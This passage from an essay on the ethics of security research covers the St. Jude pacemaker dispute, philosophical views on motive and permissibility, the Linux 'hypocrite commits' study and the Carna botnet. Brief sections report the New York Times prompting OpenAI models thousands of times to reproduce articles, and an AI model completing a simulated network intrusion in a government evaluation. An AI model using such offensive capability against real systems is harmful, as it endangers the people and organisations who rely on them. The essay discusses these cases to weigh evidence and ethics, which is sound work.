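Five days later, researchers at the University of Michigan published an experiment on one piece of the evidence, a photograph of a screen that doctors use to check and program the implants. Muddy Waters had presented the warnings on the screen as signs that an attack had made a defibrillator malfunction. *Correlation is Not Causation* (Secure Medicine, 2016) describes how the team produced the same warnings with a defibrillator of the same model that was not connected to a heart. Meanwhile, the team measured the device's electrical output, which continued at the normal rate of 40 pulses a minute. A cardiologist verified the work.

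Kevin Fu, who directed the university's centre for medical device security, compared the mistake to blaming hackers when you have forgotten to plug in your keyboard. But he called the evidence inconclusive, and said in a statement that Pressman quoted, "We're not saying the report is false". IEEE Spectrum noted that Fu had not yet tried to reproduce the attacks themselves.

The Michigan team removed one piece of support for the claim without testing the claim itself. In terms of the invented example, a reader who mistook the experiment for a failed reproduction would have lowered the probability of a flaw to something like the 0.06 in the table and concluded that there was almost certainly none.

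Other critics focused on the financial motive. The security expert Robert Graham complained that the report contained spin and outright lies. He thought it was meant to scare investors in the short term, and wrote that it was "not designed to withstand long term scrutiny". St. Jude sued Muddy Waters, MedSec and three individuals for defamation. MD+DI's *St. Jude Sues Over Cybersecurity Accusations* reports that the company cited the Michigan experiment and accused the defendants of being "concerned only about profiting from the short-sale plays". Even if they were, that had no bearing on whether anyone could attack the devices.

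The Michigan team had a commercial interest too. Fu co-founded Virta Labs, a medical device security start-up that took part in the experiment, so he was in the same line of business as MedSec. Nobody needs to know whether that influenced him, because the team described its equipment and measurements in enough detail for another laboratory to repeat the test.

### What later checks confirmed

In the autumn of 2016 a second team of experts travelled to Miami to examine MedSec's claims. They were not independent, because the security company Bishop Fox had hired them and Muddy Waters' lawyers had retained them. One member, the cryptographer Matthew Green, later described the work in *A few notes on Medsec and St. Jude Medical*, published on Cryptography Engineering. The team confirmed MedSec's most serious claim, that somebody could send a defibrillator unauthorised commands, including commands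 to deliver a shock, without first coming into close contact with the patient. The experts repeated the attack from several feet away in less than three hours. Green stressed that an attack on many patients at once was only hypothetical.

Official confirmation came on 9 January 2017 from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, and from a government cybersecurity team that later became part of the agency CISA. CISA's *St. Jude Merlin@home Transmitter Vulnerability (Update A)* (2017) credits MedSec with finding a vulnerability in the home transmitter, rates its severity at 8.9 out of 10, and records that St. Jude had validated it and produced a fix. St. Jude's validation is strong evidence because the company was suing its accusers and stood to benefit from finding them wrong.

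The forecast had so far been less accurate. Mezher (2017), in *FDA, DHS Find Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities in St. Jude Heart Devices*, pointed out that there had been neither a recall over these vulnerabilities nor a halt in sales. Abbott had completed its purchase of St. Jude the week before. St. Jude had recalled some defibrillators in October 2016, but for a battery defect unrelated to hacking.

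FDA's *Abbott (St Jude Medical Inc.) MARCS-CMS 519686* (2017), a warning letter sent to Abbott that April, casts doubt on St. Jude's denial. St. Jude had commissioned an outside security assessment in 2014. More than two years before a short-seller published a warning, the assessors told the company that an attacker could exploit a feature of its defibrillators. According to the FDA, St. Jude did not accurately incorporate the assessors' findings into its own risk ratings, so it rated risks as acceptable when the assessors thought several were poorly controlled.

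In August 2017, CISA's *Abbott Laboratories’ Accent/Anthem, Accent MRI, Assurity/Allure, and Assurity MRI Pacemaker Vulnerabilities* (2017) again credited MedSec and confirmed that a nearby, highly skilled attacker could send a pacemaker unauthorised commands or run down its battery. Abbott released an update for the pacemakers' firmware (built-in software). FDA's *Firmware Update to Address Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities* (2017) reported that 465,000 pacemakers in the United States were affected and that the agency knew of no patient harmed by an attacker.

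The FDA classed the update as a recall, but patients didn't need their pacemakers removed. They received the update at a clinic in about three minutes. The FDA and Abbott advised against precautionary replacement, and the FDA told doctors to weigh the update's own risks. In earlier updates, 0.003% of devices had stopped working completely. At that rate, about 14 pacemakers would have failed if all 465,000 had received this update.

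CISA's *Abbott Laboratories Defibrillator* (April 2018) extended the same findings to the defibrillators. Most models could be updated, but for two older ones the only fix was for a doctor to permanently switch off the device's radio. That would have ended remote monitoring by radio, which improves survival, so Abbott's advisers recommended against it for most patients.

Medtech Insight's *Despite US FDA Alert, Abbott-Muddy Waters Lawsuit Continues* (2017) reported that the lawsuit was still running in September 2017. Abbott later settled it.

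### Which claims held up

| Claim in August 2016 | What later evidence showed |
|---|---|
| An attacker could interfere with the devices | Confirmed for the transmitter, the pacemakers and the defibrillators |
| An attacker could drain the battery | Confirmed, with a lower severity score |
| The photographed screen showed an attack working | Unsupported: a device that was pacing normally produced the same warnings |
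| Low-level hackers could do it | Contradicted by the official advisories, which say "high skill" |
| A recall might follow | Partly right: a firmware update that the FDA classed as a recall |
| Repairs would take at least two years | Close: the last updates came after about 20 months |
| Close to half of revenue might disappear for about two years | No halt in sales, and production of the pacemakers continued |

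The claims that held up best were those another expert could test on a device. The weaker claims, about how easy the attacks were and what would happen to the business, were also the most likely to frighten shareholders. This fits the gap between results and conclusions in the sponsored medical studies, although one case can't establish a pattern. The skill rating is also open to some argument, because Green's team needed only cheap tools and a few hours, though they were experts and MedSec had shown them how to do it.

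Knowing about the short position was therefore useful to readers in August 2016, because it gave them a reason to wait for an independent test and to be sceptical about the revenue forecast. Those who concluded from it that there was no flaw were wrong. Whether it is acceptable to profit from a flaw in a heart device is a separate question that none of these tests could settle.

### The New York Times and Claude Mythos Preview

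People have raised similar suspicions about claims about AI. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 for using its articles without permission, and gave examples of OpenAI's models reproducing long passages almost word for word. In a court filing in February 2024, OpenAI alleged that the newspaper had "paid someone to hack OpenAI's products" and had needed tens of thousands of attempts to get these results. A lawyer for the newspaper replied that it had simply used the products to look for evidence of copying.

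The newspaper had a stake in the result, but who paid for the attempts makes no difference to whether the models produced the passages. The number of attempts does matter when estimating how often ordinary users would see copied articles. If it took tens of thousands of attempts to produce a few striking examples, those examples are good evidence that copying is possible but poor evidence that it is common, whatever the motive for making the attempts.

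In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview was unusually good at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and restricted access to it. Some sceptics suspected marketing, since a company can profit from a reputation for building AI too powerful to release. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran its own tests and found that the model was a clear advance on earlier ones. It was the first model to complete the institute's simulated attack on a company network from start to finish.

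The institute's simulated network had no active defenders, so the result does not show that the model could break into a well-defended company. The institute also did not check every claim in Anthropic's announcement. But its results add to Anthropic's own as evidence that the model's abilities were more than a sales pitch.

### True findings about chosen targets

Reproducing findings can't correct for how researchers choose which systems to attack. Suppose two companies each sell a pacemaker with ten vulnerabilities. An investor bets against one company and pays for three months of testing on its pacemaker, which turns up six. Nobody tests the other company's pacemaker. A hospital that compares the published findings will see six vulnerabilities against none and buy the untested pacemaker, which is no safer. Other laboratories could reproduce all six findings without discovering this.

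Something like this could have happened with St. Jude. MedSec examined several makers' devices, but Muddy Waters' report covered only one company. St. Jude's devices may have been the least secure, as MedSec's researchers suggested. But a short-seller also needs a company whose shares can fall a long way, and bad news about St. Jude could have endangered the takeover. The report therefore gave patients with another maker's pacemaker very little reason to feel safe.

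Money is only one influence on which systems a researcher examines. A researcher who loves puzzles may pass over a dull system that millions of people depend on, and a former employee may look only at the company that sacked him. Even a researcher with admirable motives might concentrate on the products her friends use. Automated testing involves the same choice, because somebody has to decide where to point the fuzzer.

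Researchers can help readers compare products by publishing what else they tested and which attacks failed. If MedSec had published comparable results for every maker it examined, readers could have judged whether St. Jude stood out. Without such results, a true report about one product is weak evidence about how it compares with its rivals.

### What a reader can infer from an employer

An author's employer is often the only sign of their interests a reader can see. When the Glaze paper came out, Carlini worked at Google DeepMind, which builds image generators. His co-authors were at ETH Zurich, a university.

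A reader may reasonably wonder whether an employer influences which projects get time and computing power, and whether it would let its staff publish an unwelcome result. If a company's researchers have published many attacks on competitors' products and none on its own, readers have good reason to look for outside tests of the company's products. An employer can also make a finding more reliable by giving researchers access to systems and colleagues that outsiders don't have.

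A reader cannot infer from a researcher's employer that a finding is false, that the company ordered it, or that the researcher shares the company's aims. The reader may not even know which result the company would want. A company that trains image generators might be glad to learn that artists can't block imitation, or it might worry that the news would lead to stricter copyright laws. In the case of Glaze, a reader who distrusts Google can instead look at what happened when Zhao's team ran the code.

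## Can a motive make the research right or wrong?

Suppose a researcher finds a real vulnerability in a product his rival designed. He follows every rule of coordinated disclosure, telling the maker and waiting out the agreed delay before publishing an accurate paper, but he does it all because he wants to see the rival humiliated. His motive doesn't make the finding less true. Some philosophers would say he acted permissibly but showed himself to be an unpleasant person. Others think a bad enough motive can make an act wrong even if someone else could have done the same thing innocently.

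The two sides sometimes argue about different things, because some write about intentions (what people mean to bring about) and others about motives (what moves them to act). A theory can give moral weight to one but not the other.

### The case against counting motives

The argument that motives don't affect permissibility goes roughly like this:

1. To ask whether an act is permissible is to ask which of the available options a person may choose.
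2. People can choose what to do, but they can't choose their motives at will.
3. When people work out what they may do, they look at the situation and not at their own motives.
4. So if two people do the same thing in the same situation from different motives, either both act permissibly or neither does.
5. The motive seems to matter because it affects what we think of the person, which is a separate judgement.

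The philosopher W. D. Ross gave the best-known defence of the claim about choice. In *The General Nature of What Is Right*, Ross (1939) took having a motive to mean thinking that an act would have a certain character and wanting to do an act of that kind. Nobody can produce a belief or a desire on the spot, so Ross thought that people could cultivate motives over time but not "manufacture them at a moment's notice". A duty must be something a person can do here and now, so it can't include having a particular motive.

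Ross considered a man who repays a debt only because he hopes to tempt his creditor into reckless speculation with the money. Ross thought the man had met his obligation, but that the repayment had no moral worth. A man who paid all his debts for selfish reasons would still have neglected one of his most important duties, which is to cultivate better motives.

*The Right and the Morally Good*, Crisp's commentary on an earlier version of this argument, points out a gap in it. Some people already have the good motive. The spiteful researcher may also care about the product's users, and if he does, telling him to act from that concern doesn't require him to create a new desire. Ross answered that such a person's duty is to do what the good motive would lead him to do. Here both motives would lead the researcher to send the report, so on Ross's view he does his duty by sending it.

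Ross also argued that when people try to discover their duty, they look at the situation, meaning the possible acts and how those would affect others, and not at their motives for acting. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson later made a similar point about intention in *Self-Defense* (1991). She imagined a pilot who asks whether he may bomb a town that has both a munitions factory and a children's hospital. She thought it would be very odd to tell him that he may if he intends to destroy the factory but not if he intends to kill the children. In her view, he should not have to decide by "looking inward" for his intention.

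Thomson also described Alfred, who buys what he thinks is poison to kill his dying wife, but which is actually the only cure for her illness. Thomson thought Alfred may give it to his wife, since she needs it to live, although he is gravely at fault if he does so to kill her. She concluded that neither a person's intention nor their fault affects whether they may do something. Her examples are about intention, but the conclusion about fault would cover malicious motives too.

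Thomson's point applies fairly well to attack research. Suppose a researcher asks an ethics board whether she may test a hospital's booking system. The board should ask whether the hospital has agreed, what could break and how she will store any records she sees. It would be strange for the board to reply that she may go ahead if she is curious but not if she dislikes the system's supplier. The board might well ask what she plans to do with her results, but that question is about her later actions rather than her motive.

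Mill, in *Utilitarianism*, made a narrower claim than Thomson did. He treated motives as morally irrelevant only when they make no difference to the act, and held that "the morality of the action depends entirely upon the intention". He could therefore condemn a tyrant who rescues an enemy in order to torture him.

T. M. Scanlon, a Harvard philosopher, tried to explain why people nevertheless feel that reasons matter to permissibility. In his half of Scanlon and Dancy's *Intention and Permissibility* (2000), he distinguished between using a moral principle in advance, to decide what to do, and using it afterwards, to judge how someone made a decision. He discussed Thomson's example of a doctor who dislikes a dying patient in great pain. The patient wants the only drug that will relieve the pain, which will also kill him. If the doctor enjoys the thought of being rid of him, that is a serious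 fault in her, but it doesn't follow that the patient should have to wait until a kinder doctor comes on duty.

Scanlon (2008), in *Moral Dimensions*, developed this into a general view. Grover's review of the book, also titled *Moral Dimensions*, summarises the view as holding that an agent's reasons rarely affect whether an act is permissible but do affect its meaning, and that blame is a response to meaning. Gibbard, in *Shoulds and Shouldn’ts*, illustrates the difference with a tyrant who spares an innocent man from torture only for the good publicity. The tyrant does what morality demands, but the man has no reason to think that the tyrant values his life. Similarly, a rival who learns why the researcher chose his product may reasonably stop inviting the researcher to dinner, even if he can't say that the researcher should have kept quiet.

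### Double effect and the importance of intention

The main opposing tradition is the doctrine of double effect, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* traces to Thomas Aquinas's discussion of self-defence. According to the doctrine, a person may sometimes cause a serious harm as a side effect of doing good when it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to the same good. In one traditional version, the act has to meet four conditions:

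- The act is good in itself, or at least indifferent.
- The person intends the good effect and not the bad one.
- The bad effect is not the means of producing the good one.
- There is a serious enough reason for allowing the bad effect.

Many versions also require people to keep the harm as small as they can. In the standard illustration, a tactical bomber attacks a military target and foresees that civilians nearby will die, while a terror bomber kills the same number of civilians to frighten the enemy into surrender. Defenders of the doctrine think the tactical bomber may be acting permissibly but the terror bomber is not.

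Suppose, in a similar case in security, that a maker refuses to fix a vulnerability, and an academic and a consultant each publish the same working exploit for it on the same day. The academic wants users to see the danger and switch the product off, though she foresees that some criminals will use the exploit. The consultant wants criminals to use it, because he thinks only a wave of break-ins will force the maker to act. Under double effect, the consultant acted wrongly, while the academic acted permissibly only if the warning does enough good and she had no safer way to give it.

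Both may act out of concern for users, so their motives can be the same. The doctrine separates them by what each intends to bring about, so it can't simply be used against researchers who act for money or fun.

It is also hard to say exactly what someone intends. The consultant might claim he only wanted the maker to believe break-ins were happening, and would have been just as pleased with a false alarm. The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* calls this the problem of closeness. Some harms are so close to a person's chosen means that calling them side effects seems artificial, but nobody has found an agreed way to draw the line.

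In *Intention, Permissibility, Terrorism, and War*, McMahan (2009) defended the relevance of intention, though he thought double effect had probably become a minority view among moral philosophers. He answered Thomson that people needn't inspect their intentions to decide what is permissible, since they usually form those intentions after deciding what they may do. But a terror bomber who already has a plan might want to know whether he may drop the bombs for the reason he has in mind, and McMahan would tell him that he may not.

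McMahan also questioned the example of Alfred, because Alfred has a false belief about the substance he plans to give his wife. An act may be permissible given the facts but not given the person's beliefs or evidence. McMahan therefore thought there was no single answer to whether Alfred may give her the substance.

McMahan's most useful reply here concerns Scanlon's example of a woman who rescues a man she hates, only to keep his heir, her political opponent, from inheriting money for a campaign. Scanlon thought it was clearly permissible for her to save him, and McMahan agreed. But McMahan pointed out that her reason isn't wrongful, because there is nothing wrong with wanting an opponent to have less to spend. In his view, people don't have to act for the right reason and need only avoid wrongful ones. For example, someone who refrains from theft just to stay out of prison does nothing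 wrong.

Scanlon had objected that people can't choose what to see as a reason, much as Ross had said they can't choose their motives. McMahan replied with the example of a person who could easily save a stranger but cares nothing for her and would gain nothing by it. If people had duties only where they could choose to see the force of the reason, this person would have no duty to save her, which McMahan thought absurd. We expect people to think harder about what counts as a reason, and we condemn them if they don't.

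Matthew Hanser and Ralph Wedgwood also defend the view that intention matters to permissibility. In *Permissibility and Practical Inference* (2005), Hanser compared acting with reasoning. A person can have excellent evidence for a belief and still hold it for a foolish reason. Hanser thought that a person can likewise do something there was good reason to do and yet act impermissibly in doing it for the reason he did. In *Defending Double Effect* (2011), Wedgwood argued that people are more deeply involved, as agents, in a harm they intend than in one they only foresee, so the reason against causing it is stronger. In *Acts, intentions, and moral permissibility* (2003), FitzPatrick replies to Thomson that double effect, properly stated, doesn't make permissibility depend on a particular agent's character.

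### Sverdlik's case for motive

Most of these writers defend intention, and full defences of motive are harder to find. Steven Sverdlik gives one in *Motive and Rightness* (2011), which Pendergraft reviewed under the same title. Sverdlik defines a motive as the ultimate desire that explains why an act occurred or had some feature. He argues that at least one act would be permissible if done from one motive and wrong if done from another, because of the difference in motive. This thesis is modest, since a single example would prove it.

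Sverdlik gives the example of refusing to shake someone's hand. Usually people may decline a handshake, but it seems wrong to decline one out of racism. He explains this by consequences. A motive can influence how someone carries out an act and how others respond to it, so the motive can be bad because of its effects, even if it isn't bad in itself. For example, a killing done for revenge will generally have different effects from one done out of greed.

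Sverdlik admits that this explanation has a drawback. If the racist hides his motive so perfectly that it makes no difference to how he acts or how anyone sees his action, the theory gives no grounds for saying that the motive made the refusal wrong. Pendergraft finds that odd. He is inclined to agree that motives matter, but suspects that they can make an act wrong but never obligatory.

| Writer or doctrine | Subject | Can it make an otherwise permissible act wrong? |
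|---|---|---|
| Mill | Motive | Only if it changes the act |
| Mill | Intention | Yes |
| Ross | Motive | No |
| Thomson | Intention | No |
| Scanlon | Intention and motive | Rarely |
| Double effect | Intention | Yes, when the harm is serious |
| McMahan | Intention, or the reason for acting | Yes, if it is wrongful |
| Hanser | The reason for acting | Yes |
| Wedgwood | Intention | Yes |
| Sverdlik | Motive | Sometimes |

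The line between intention and motive isn't always sharp. As Scanlon noted in 2000, when we ask a person what her intention was, we are often asking why she did it. Her answer may be what others would call her motive. The spiteful researcher wants his rival to suffer and also intends to bring that about.

### The malicious prosecutor

Jeremy Bentham gave an example close to the researcher's situation. A prosecutor brings a case against a guilty man out of malice, but has good evidence and follows proper procedure. Henry Sidgwick took up the example in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874). He thought the prosecutor ought to resist his malice as far as he could, but might still have a duty to prosecute if he failed to get rid of it.

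Michael Slote disagreed in *Morals from Motives* (2001), where he judged acts by the motives they express. On this view, the prosecutor acts wrongly if malice drives him. The obvious objection is that a guilty man will then go free because the prosecutor dislikes him. A defender of a theory like Slote's can reply that dropping the case would also express a bad motive, such as indifference to the public, and that a prosecutor who recognises his own malice can hand the case to a colleague.

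That works in an office with several prosecutors. If nobody else is available, the theory seems to leave him no permissible option except to feel differently, and Ross thought a person could not do that at will. Sidgwick's answer is more convincing here, because the victims need the prosecution and can't wait for his feelings to improve.

The law of malicious prosecution supports Slote less than it first appears to. Malice is an element of this civil wrong, but in common-law countries the person suing must also show that there was no reasonable and probable cause for the charge. The claim therefore fails if the prosecution was well founded, even if it was brought out of spite, and it also fails if the prosecution was groundless but brought honestly. One historical reason for requiring malice was to encourage private citizens, who once brought most prosecutions, to prosecute without fear of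 being sued for an honest mistake.

Law-Smith (2024) argues that the nature and limits of a prosecutor's public office better justify the malice requirement in Canadian law. If that is right, malice may matter more for prosecutors than for most people, because the public gives them their powers for a particular purpose. An independent researcher who studies a product she bought in a shop holds no such office. A tester trusted with confidential access to a company's systems is closer to the prosecutor's position, as is a coordinator who receives other people's reports in confidence. If either used that position to take revenge, the company or the people who sent the reports could complain that they had trusted them for a different purpose.

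### Hurting a rival by the rules

An accurate report usually only embarrasses a designer, while a conviction can send a man to prison, so the spiteful researcher is easier to defend than the prosecutor in this respect. The doctrine of double effect applies to serious harms, and it is doubtful whether embarrassment over a real fault is one. McMahan's test is harder to apply, because wanting to beat a rival is an acceptable reason but wanting to see him humiliated may not be.

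The users can't object to the report, because it gives them the warning they need. The rival might object that he has a right not to be the target of someone's malice. The philosopher Frances Kamm rejected the corresponding claim about the bombers. She thought the victims have no right that the bomber refrain unless his reason is good. McMahan sides with Warren Quinn, who thought people have stronger rights against harms that others intend. But even Quinn's view would give the rival a very weak complaint, since he has no right to keep users ignorant of the flaw.

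If a motive doesn't affect what a researcher does, it is hard to find anything wrong with his actions. In practice, though, a wish to hurt someone is likely to affect his choices, and it could easily do so in three places.

A researcher may choose a target because a rival made it. This is usually permissible, since nobody has a duty to examine every product equally. It might also lead him to a vulnerability that everyone else missed. But he is at fault if he writes as though he had compared several products and found the rival's to be the worst.

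He may also time publication to embarrass his rival. Suppose the agreed delay ends on Monday and he waits until Thursday, when the rival is giving an important talk. If users are exposed during those three days, he has put them at risk to make the embarrassment worse. If everyone already has the fix, waiting is petty but doesn't harm users.

The paper's tone is the one thing that spite can still affect. Mocking the designer doesn't help anyone repair the product, and it may make the next maker less willing to cooperate.

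We can describe what is wrong in each case without mentioning spite. Comparing products misleadingly out of laziness, or leaving users exposed because of a holiday, would be just as wrong. The spite explains why he did it and gives other people a reason to look closely at how he treated this rival. This fits Mill's position and most of Sverdlik's, since Sverdlik thinks motives matter largely through their effect on how people act and how others respond.

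Refusing a handshake out of racism is the most difficult case for the view that motive matters only when it affects conduct. Suppose a researcher examines only products made by people of one ethnicity, because he despises them, and reports each vulnerability correctly. Most people would think he was doing something wrong, partly because he imposes a burden on one group that he doesn't impose on others. But a handshake is almost entirely a way of showing respect, so refusing one out of contempt defeats its purpose, whereas a vulnerability report is mainly a way of telling people about a danger, and it does that whatever its author thinks of the maker.

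Someone can think that a spiteful researcher acts wrongly without wanting anyone to stop him. McMahan imagines a commander choosing between two pilots for a justified raid. One would fly for the right reason but would probably miss, and the other is competent but wants to kill children there. McMahan thinks that the competent pilot would be acting impermissibly, but that the commander may send him anyway. A maker that receives a spiteful but accurate report has a much easier choice than the commander, and should repair the product.

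### Profit from a falling share price

The arrangement between MedSec and Muddy Waters, in which an investor bet against a maker of heart devices before publishing claims about the devices' security, raises the same question about money. Greed is a common motive in security work, and few people object when a bug hunter takes a reward. Pendergraft discusses a worry he calls "moral alchemy", which also applies here. If wanting money isn't wrong and publishing a true report isn't wrong, it is puzzling how combining them could be wrong.

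In this case the bet gives the short-seller a financial reason not to tell the maker first. The investor earns nothing unless the share price falls, which is more likely if the news is a surprise, sounds alarming and comes before there is a fix. A bug hunter who works through a company's reward programme is normally paid for telling the maker, and for patients this is the more important difference between the two.

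If a children's charity made the same bet to pay for a new hospital wing, and published the same report on the same day without telling the maker, its motive would be admirable. Patients would have just as much to complain about, though, because they would still hear about the danger before anyone could offer them a repair. If a greedy investor paid for research, told the maker, and placed his bet only when a fix was ready and the news was about to come out, most of the objection on behalf of patients would be gone. Some people would still dislike the trade, and it might raise questions of securities law.

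The answer is less clear under the doctrine of double effect. The investor intends the price to fall, and shareholders lose money when it does. But if the report is true, the shares were overpriced, and it isn't obvious that shareholders have a right to keep the benefit of other people's ignorance. The patients' fear is a side effect, unless the investor is counting on frightened patients to drive the price down. In that case he is using their fear as a means, which is harder to justify under the doctrine than causing fear he only foresaw.

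The bet may well make this kind of research wrong, because it pays people to withhold a warning from the maker and to exaggerate the danger. Greed by itself doesn't make the research wrong, and an arrangement without those incentives should be judged differently.

### The "hypocrite commits" study

If a bad motive rarely makes good conduct wrong, can a good motive make bad conduct right? Research by Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota raised that question in 2021. Anyone may propose changes to open-source software, and they wanted to know whether someone could slip in vulnerabilities by disguising them as small improvements. They called such changes "hypocrite commits".

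In August 2020 the researchers tested this on the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system used on a huge number of servers and phones. Using false names, they sent its developers a few small fixes that would also have introduced weaknesses. They planned to point out the problem and supply a correct version as soon as a reviewer approved a change, so that no faulty code would reach users. The university's review board decided that the work was not research on human subjects.

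The developers, many of whom had not known about the experiment, were furious. In April 2021 Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the kernel's senior maintainers, received more dubious changes from someone at the university. He suspected another experiment and banned the university's contributions. The researchers apologised. They wrote that their goal had been to improve the security of Linux, and that they hadn't asked for permission because the maintainers would then have been on the lookout. They withdrew the paper, which a leading security conference had already accepted.

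A technical board of the Linux Foundation, the non-profit that supports the kernel, reported in May that developers had caught or ignored all the faulty changes. But the developers no longer trusted the university's earlier work and had to review 435 past contributions. They found 349 correct and 39 in need of repair. The rest had already been fixed, no longer mattered or were excluded for other reasons.

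We have no good reason to doubt that the researchers wanted to make Linux safer. The doctrine of double effect also gives little reason to condemn them, since they didn't intend anyone to run vulnerable code. They were wrong to deceive the reviewers and use their time for an experiment without anyone's agreement. The reviewers would have lost the same amount of time whatever the researchers' motive.

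The researchers could probably have found a better method. Companies often hire people to test their staff by deception, and tell only a few managers so that everyone else behaves normally. The researchers could have asked a few senior maintainers to approve the study and keep it from the reviewers. That would still have deceived the reviewers, but someone responsible for the project would have agreed to the study and could have stopped it.

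### The Carna botnet

In 2012, an anonymous researcher went much further and took control of about 420,000 devices, many of them home routers, without their owners' permission. The researcher used this botnet, called Carna, to survey the whole internet, and published the results for free in March 2013 as the *Internet Census 2012*.

The researcher seems to have tried to be considerate. The program ran at low priority to avoid slowing the devices, disappeared when an owner restarted one, and came with a note with a contact address. In the accompanying report, the researcher hoped that the data would be useful and would draw attention to how badly protected the devices were, and also wrote that running the botnet was a great deal of fun. Many people who do lawful attack research have the same mix of curiosity, enjoyment and concern for the public.

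None of these motives gave the researcher permission to use 420,000 devices. The owners had not agreed, and most could not have known about it. No one can test a program on every kind of cheap router beforehand to make sure it does no damage. The survey also wasn't urgent. *An Internet Census Taken by an Illegal Botnet* (Krenc, Hohlfeld and Feldmann, 2014) examined the data and concluded that it was genuine but had methodological flaws. The paper also pointed out that others had already done surveys of similar size by legitimate means.

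### Spafford's argument, and some replies

Eugene Spafford, a computer scientist at Purdue University, had rejected this kind of justification twenty years earlier in *Are Computer Hacker Break-ins Ethical?* (1992). He examined intruders' common excuses, such as that they were exposing poor security, learning how computers worked, using otherwise idle machines or protecting the public from the misuse of data. He thought people should judge the break-in itself, because nobody can know all its consequences beforehand.

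Some people said they were exposing poor security, and he replied that someone who finds a weakness can report it without using it. He also denied that any break-in is harmless, because an administrator who discovers an intruder can't trust a note saying that nothing has changed and has to check the system. Linux developers faced a similar problem in 2021, when they could no longer trust the university's earlier contributions without checking them.

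Spafford allowed an exception for extreme situations such as a life-threatening emergency. If a patient will die unless a doctor sees certain medical records, and nobody authorised to open them can be reached, it may be right to break in. The exception depends on the emergency, not on the intruder's character. A vain person who breaks in to save the patient, hoping to appear in the newspapers, does what the situation calls for, just as a kinder person would.

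A consequentialist, who judges acts by their results, could object that Spafford is too strict in requiring that someone's life be at stake, even when a small intrusion would prevent a great deal of damage. Suppose criminals are about to wipe thousands of home computers, the owners can't be warned in time, and a researcher could block the attack by making a small, reversible change to each machine. Many people would think she should. Her aim gives her a reason to act, provided the danger is real, her method is likely to work, and she has no less intrusive way to prevent the damage.

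It is harder to judge someone who breaks in because she honestly but wrongly believes that there is an emergency. Under McMahan's distinction between senses of permissibility, the break-in was wrong given the facts but may have been permissible given the evidence she had, if she had checked as carefully as the time allowed. Her concern for others doesn't replace that check and could make her less careful about it, since people who are sure that they are helping may not look very hard for reasons to stop. Ross similarly thought that people should examine their motives because a person who wants to do something can easily persuade himself that it is his duty.

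## What credit or blame a researcher deserves

Many philosophers who disagree with Scanlon about permissibility agree with him that people's reasons affect how much credit or blame they deserve.

In the *Groundwork*, Kant describes a shopkeeper who charges everyone the same fair price because a reputation for honesty is good for business. Kant thought this act was right but had no moral worth. The philosopher David Velleman describes the man Kant preferred, who wants to shortchange his customers and refrains only because cheating is wrong. Many readers find it odd to admire someone more for having to resist a wish to cheat.

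A freelancer who reports a vulnerability only for the advertised reward is much like the first shopkeeper. The company has made honesty profitable for him. It owes him the money and may admire his skill, but he hasn't earned moral credit for protecting its customers.

### Acting for the right reasons

In *Moral Worth*, Arpaly (2002) argues that the shopkeeper gets no credit for his honesty because his reason for acting has nothing to do with what makes fair prices right. His honesty would seem accidental, she argues, even in a world where profit always led to fair dealing, so she rejects the explanation that he gets no credit because the profit motive will sometimes lead him to cheat. She compares him to someone who reads *Lolita* for the scandal and so happens to read a great novel.

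Arpaly argues that people deserve praise for a right act when they do it for the reasons that make it right, and more praise the deeper their concern. They needn't think of those reasons as moral ones. Huckleberry Finn helps Jim escape from slavery while believing that this is wrong. On one reading of the novel, he helps because he has come to see Jim as a person like himself, and Arpaly thinks he deserves praise if that is his reason. Similarly, a researcher who would be embarrassed to talk about doing good could still earn credit for withholding an exploit because releasing it would get people hurt.

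Markovits (2010), in *Acting for the Right Reasons*, defends a similar view, that an act has moral worth if the person does it for the reasons that justify it. She imagines a dog-lover who risks his life to save a drowning stranger, but who would have ignored the stranger if his dog had been there. In her view he still deserves credit, because credit depends on why he acted this time.

*From duty for the right reasons* (Toppinen, 2018) gives an example closer to attack research. A swordfighter leads a horde of zombies away from a village. She doesn't care about the villagers and only wants to practise, so she does the right thing by accident. A researcher who attacks systems purely for fun is in much the same position. Publishing an attack is usually right because it warns the people who rely on the system, but he would have been just as happy with a puzzle that affected nobody. He deserves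 neither moral credit nor blame for the warning.

Carlini doesn't claim to act purely for fun. He says he published the Glaze paper early to protect artists. If that was his reason, he deserves credit for publishing early. By Markovits's reasoning, he deserves it even if he would have ignored Glaze had the problem been dull.

The philosopher Paulina Sliwa objects that a good aim isn't enough to give an act moral worth. In an example that Toppinen discusses, Jean gives a friend a lift to spare her the embarrassment of being late for a meeting. The same desire could lead Jean to murder an ex-boyfriend who embarrasses her friend. Sliwa concludes that moral worth requires wanting to do what is right and knowing that the act is right. Her objection also applies to security researchers with altruistic aims. The anonymous researcher behind the Carna botnet seems to have meant well, but still took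 over other people's devices.

### A commitment that limits curiosity

Barbara Herman made a related point in 1981 with an example about art thieves, summarised in course notes from Pomona College. A sympathetic person sees someone struggling with a heavy box and wants to help, but the box is full of stolen art. Herman thought people also need what she called a "limiting condition", a commitment to do what they want only if it isn't wrong. Similarly, a wish to save money can stop someone from buying an expensive car without being their reason for wanting a car.

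A researcher can be curious and also hold a commitment like this. Curiosity may lead her to a problem and keep her working on it all night, while the commitment stops her from testing her idea on a hospital's live system. So a researcher who explains her work by saying "I do it for fun" hasn't told us what would make her stop.

Herman thought an act had moral worth only if duty was its primary motive, so having this commitment in the background wasn't enough. Research that begins in curiosity and merely passes the test would therefore be acceptable but earn no moral credit. But if the researcher gives up an experiment because somebody would get hurt, duty is her reason, and that decision can have moral worth.

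Other Kantians have tried to rely more on the background commitment. In *Doubts about Duty as a Secondary Motive*, Isserow (2022) compares one version to a sieve that filters out wrong options, and another to a bodyguard who steps in only when a person is about to do wrong. She argues that the sieve has the same problems as making duty the main motive, and that the bodyguard can't support a plausible account of moral worth. A researcher might never be about to do wrong in her whole career, and it would be strange to credit all her useful reports to a motive that never had to step in.

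### The Berkeley enrolment flaw

Carlini's account of the vulnerability he kept private at Berkeley is a good test of whether he has such a commitment. The flaw would have let him change other students' enrolment. Combined with a flaw in the university's email, it could have let him withdraw every student. He kept quiet mainly because he thought a public warning would help nobody, and he adds that no other university was likely to adopt the system. He also says that other people could easily have exploited the flaw and that fixing it would have taken a while.

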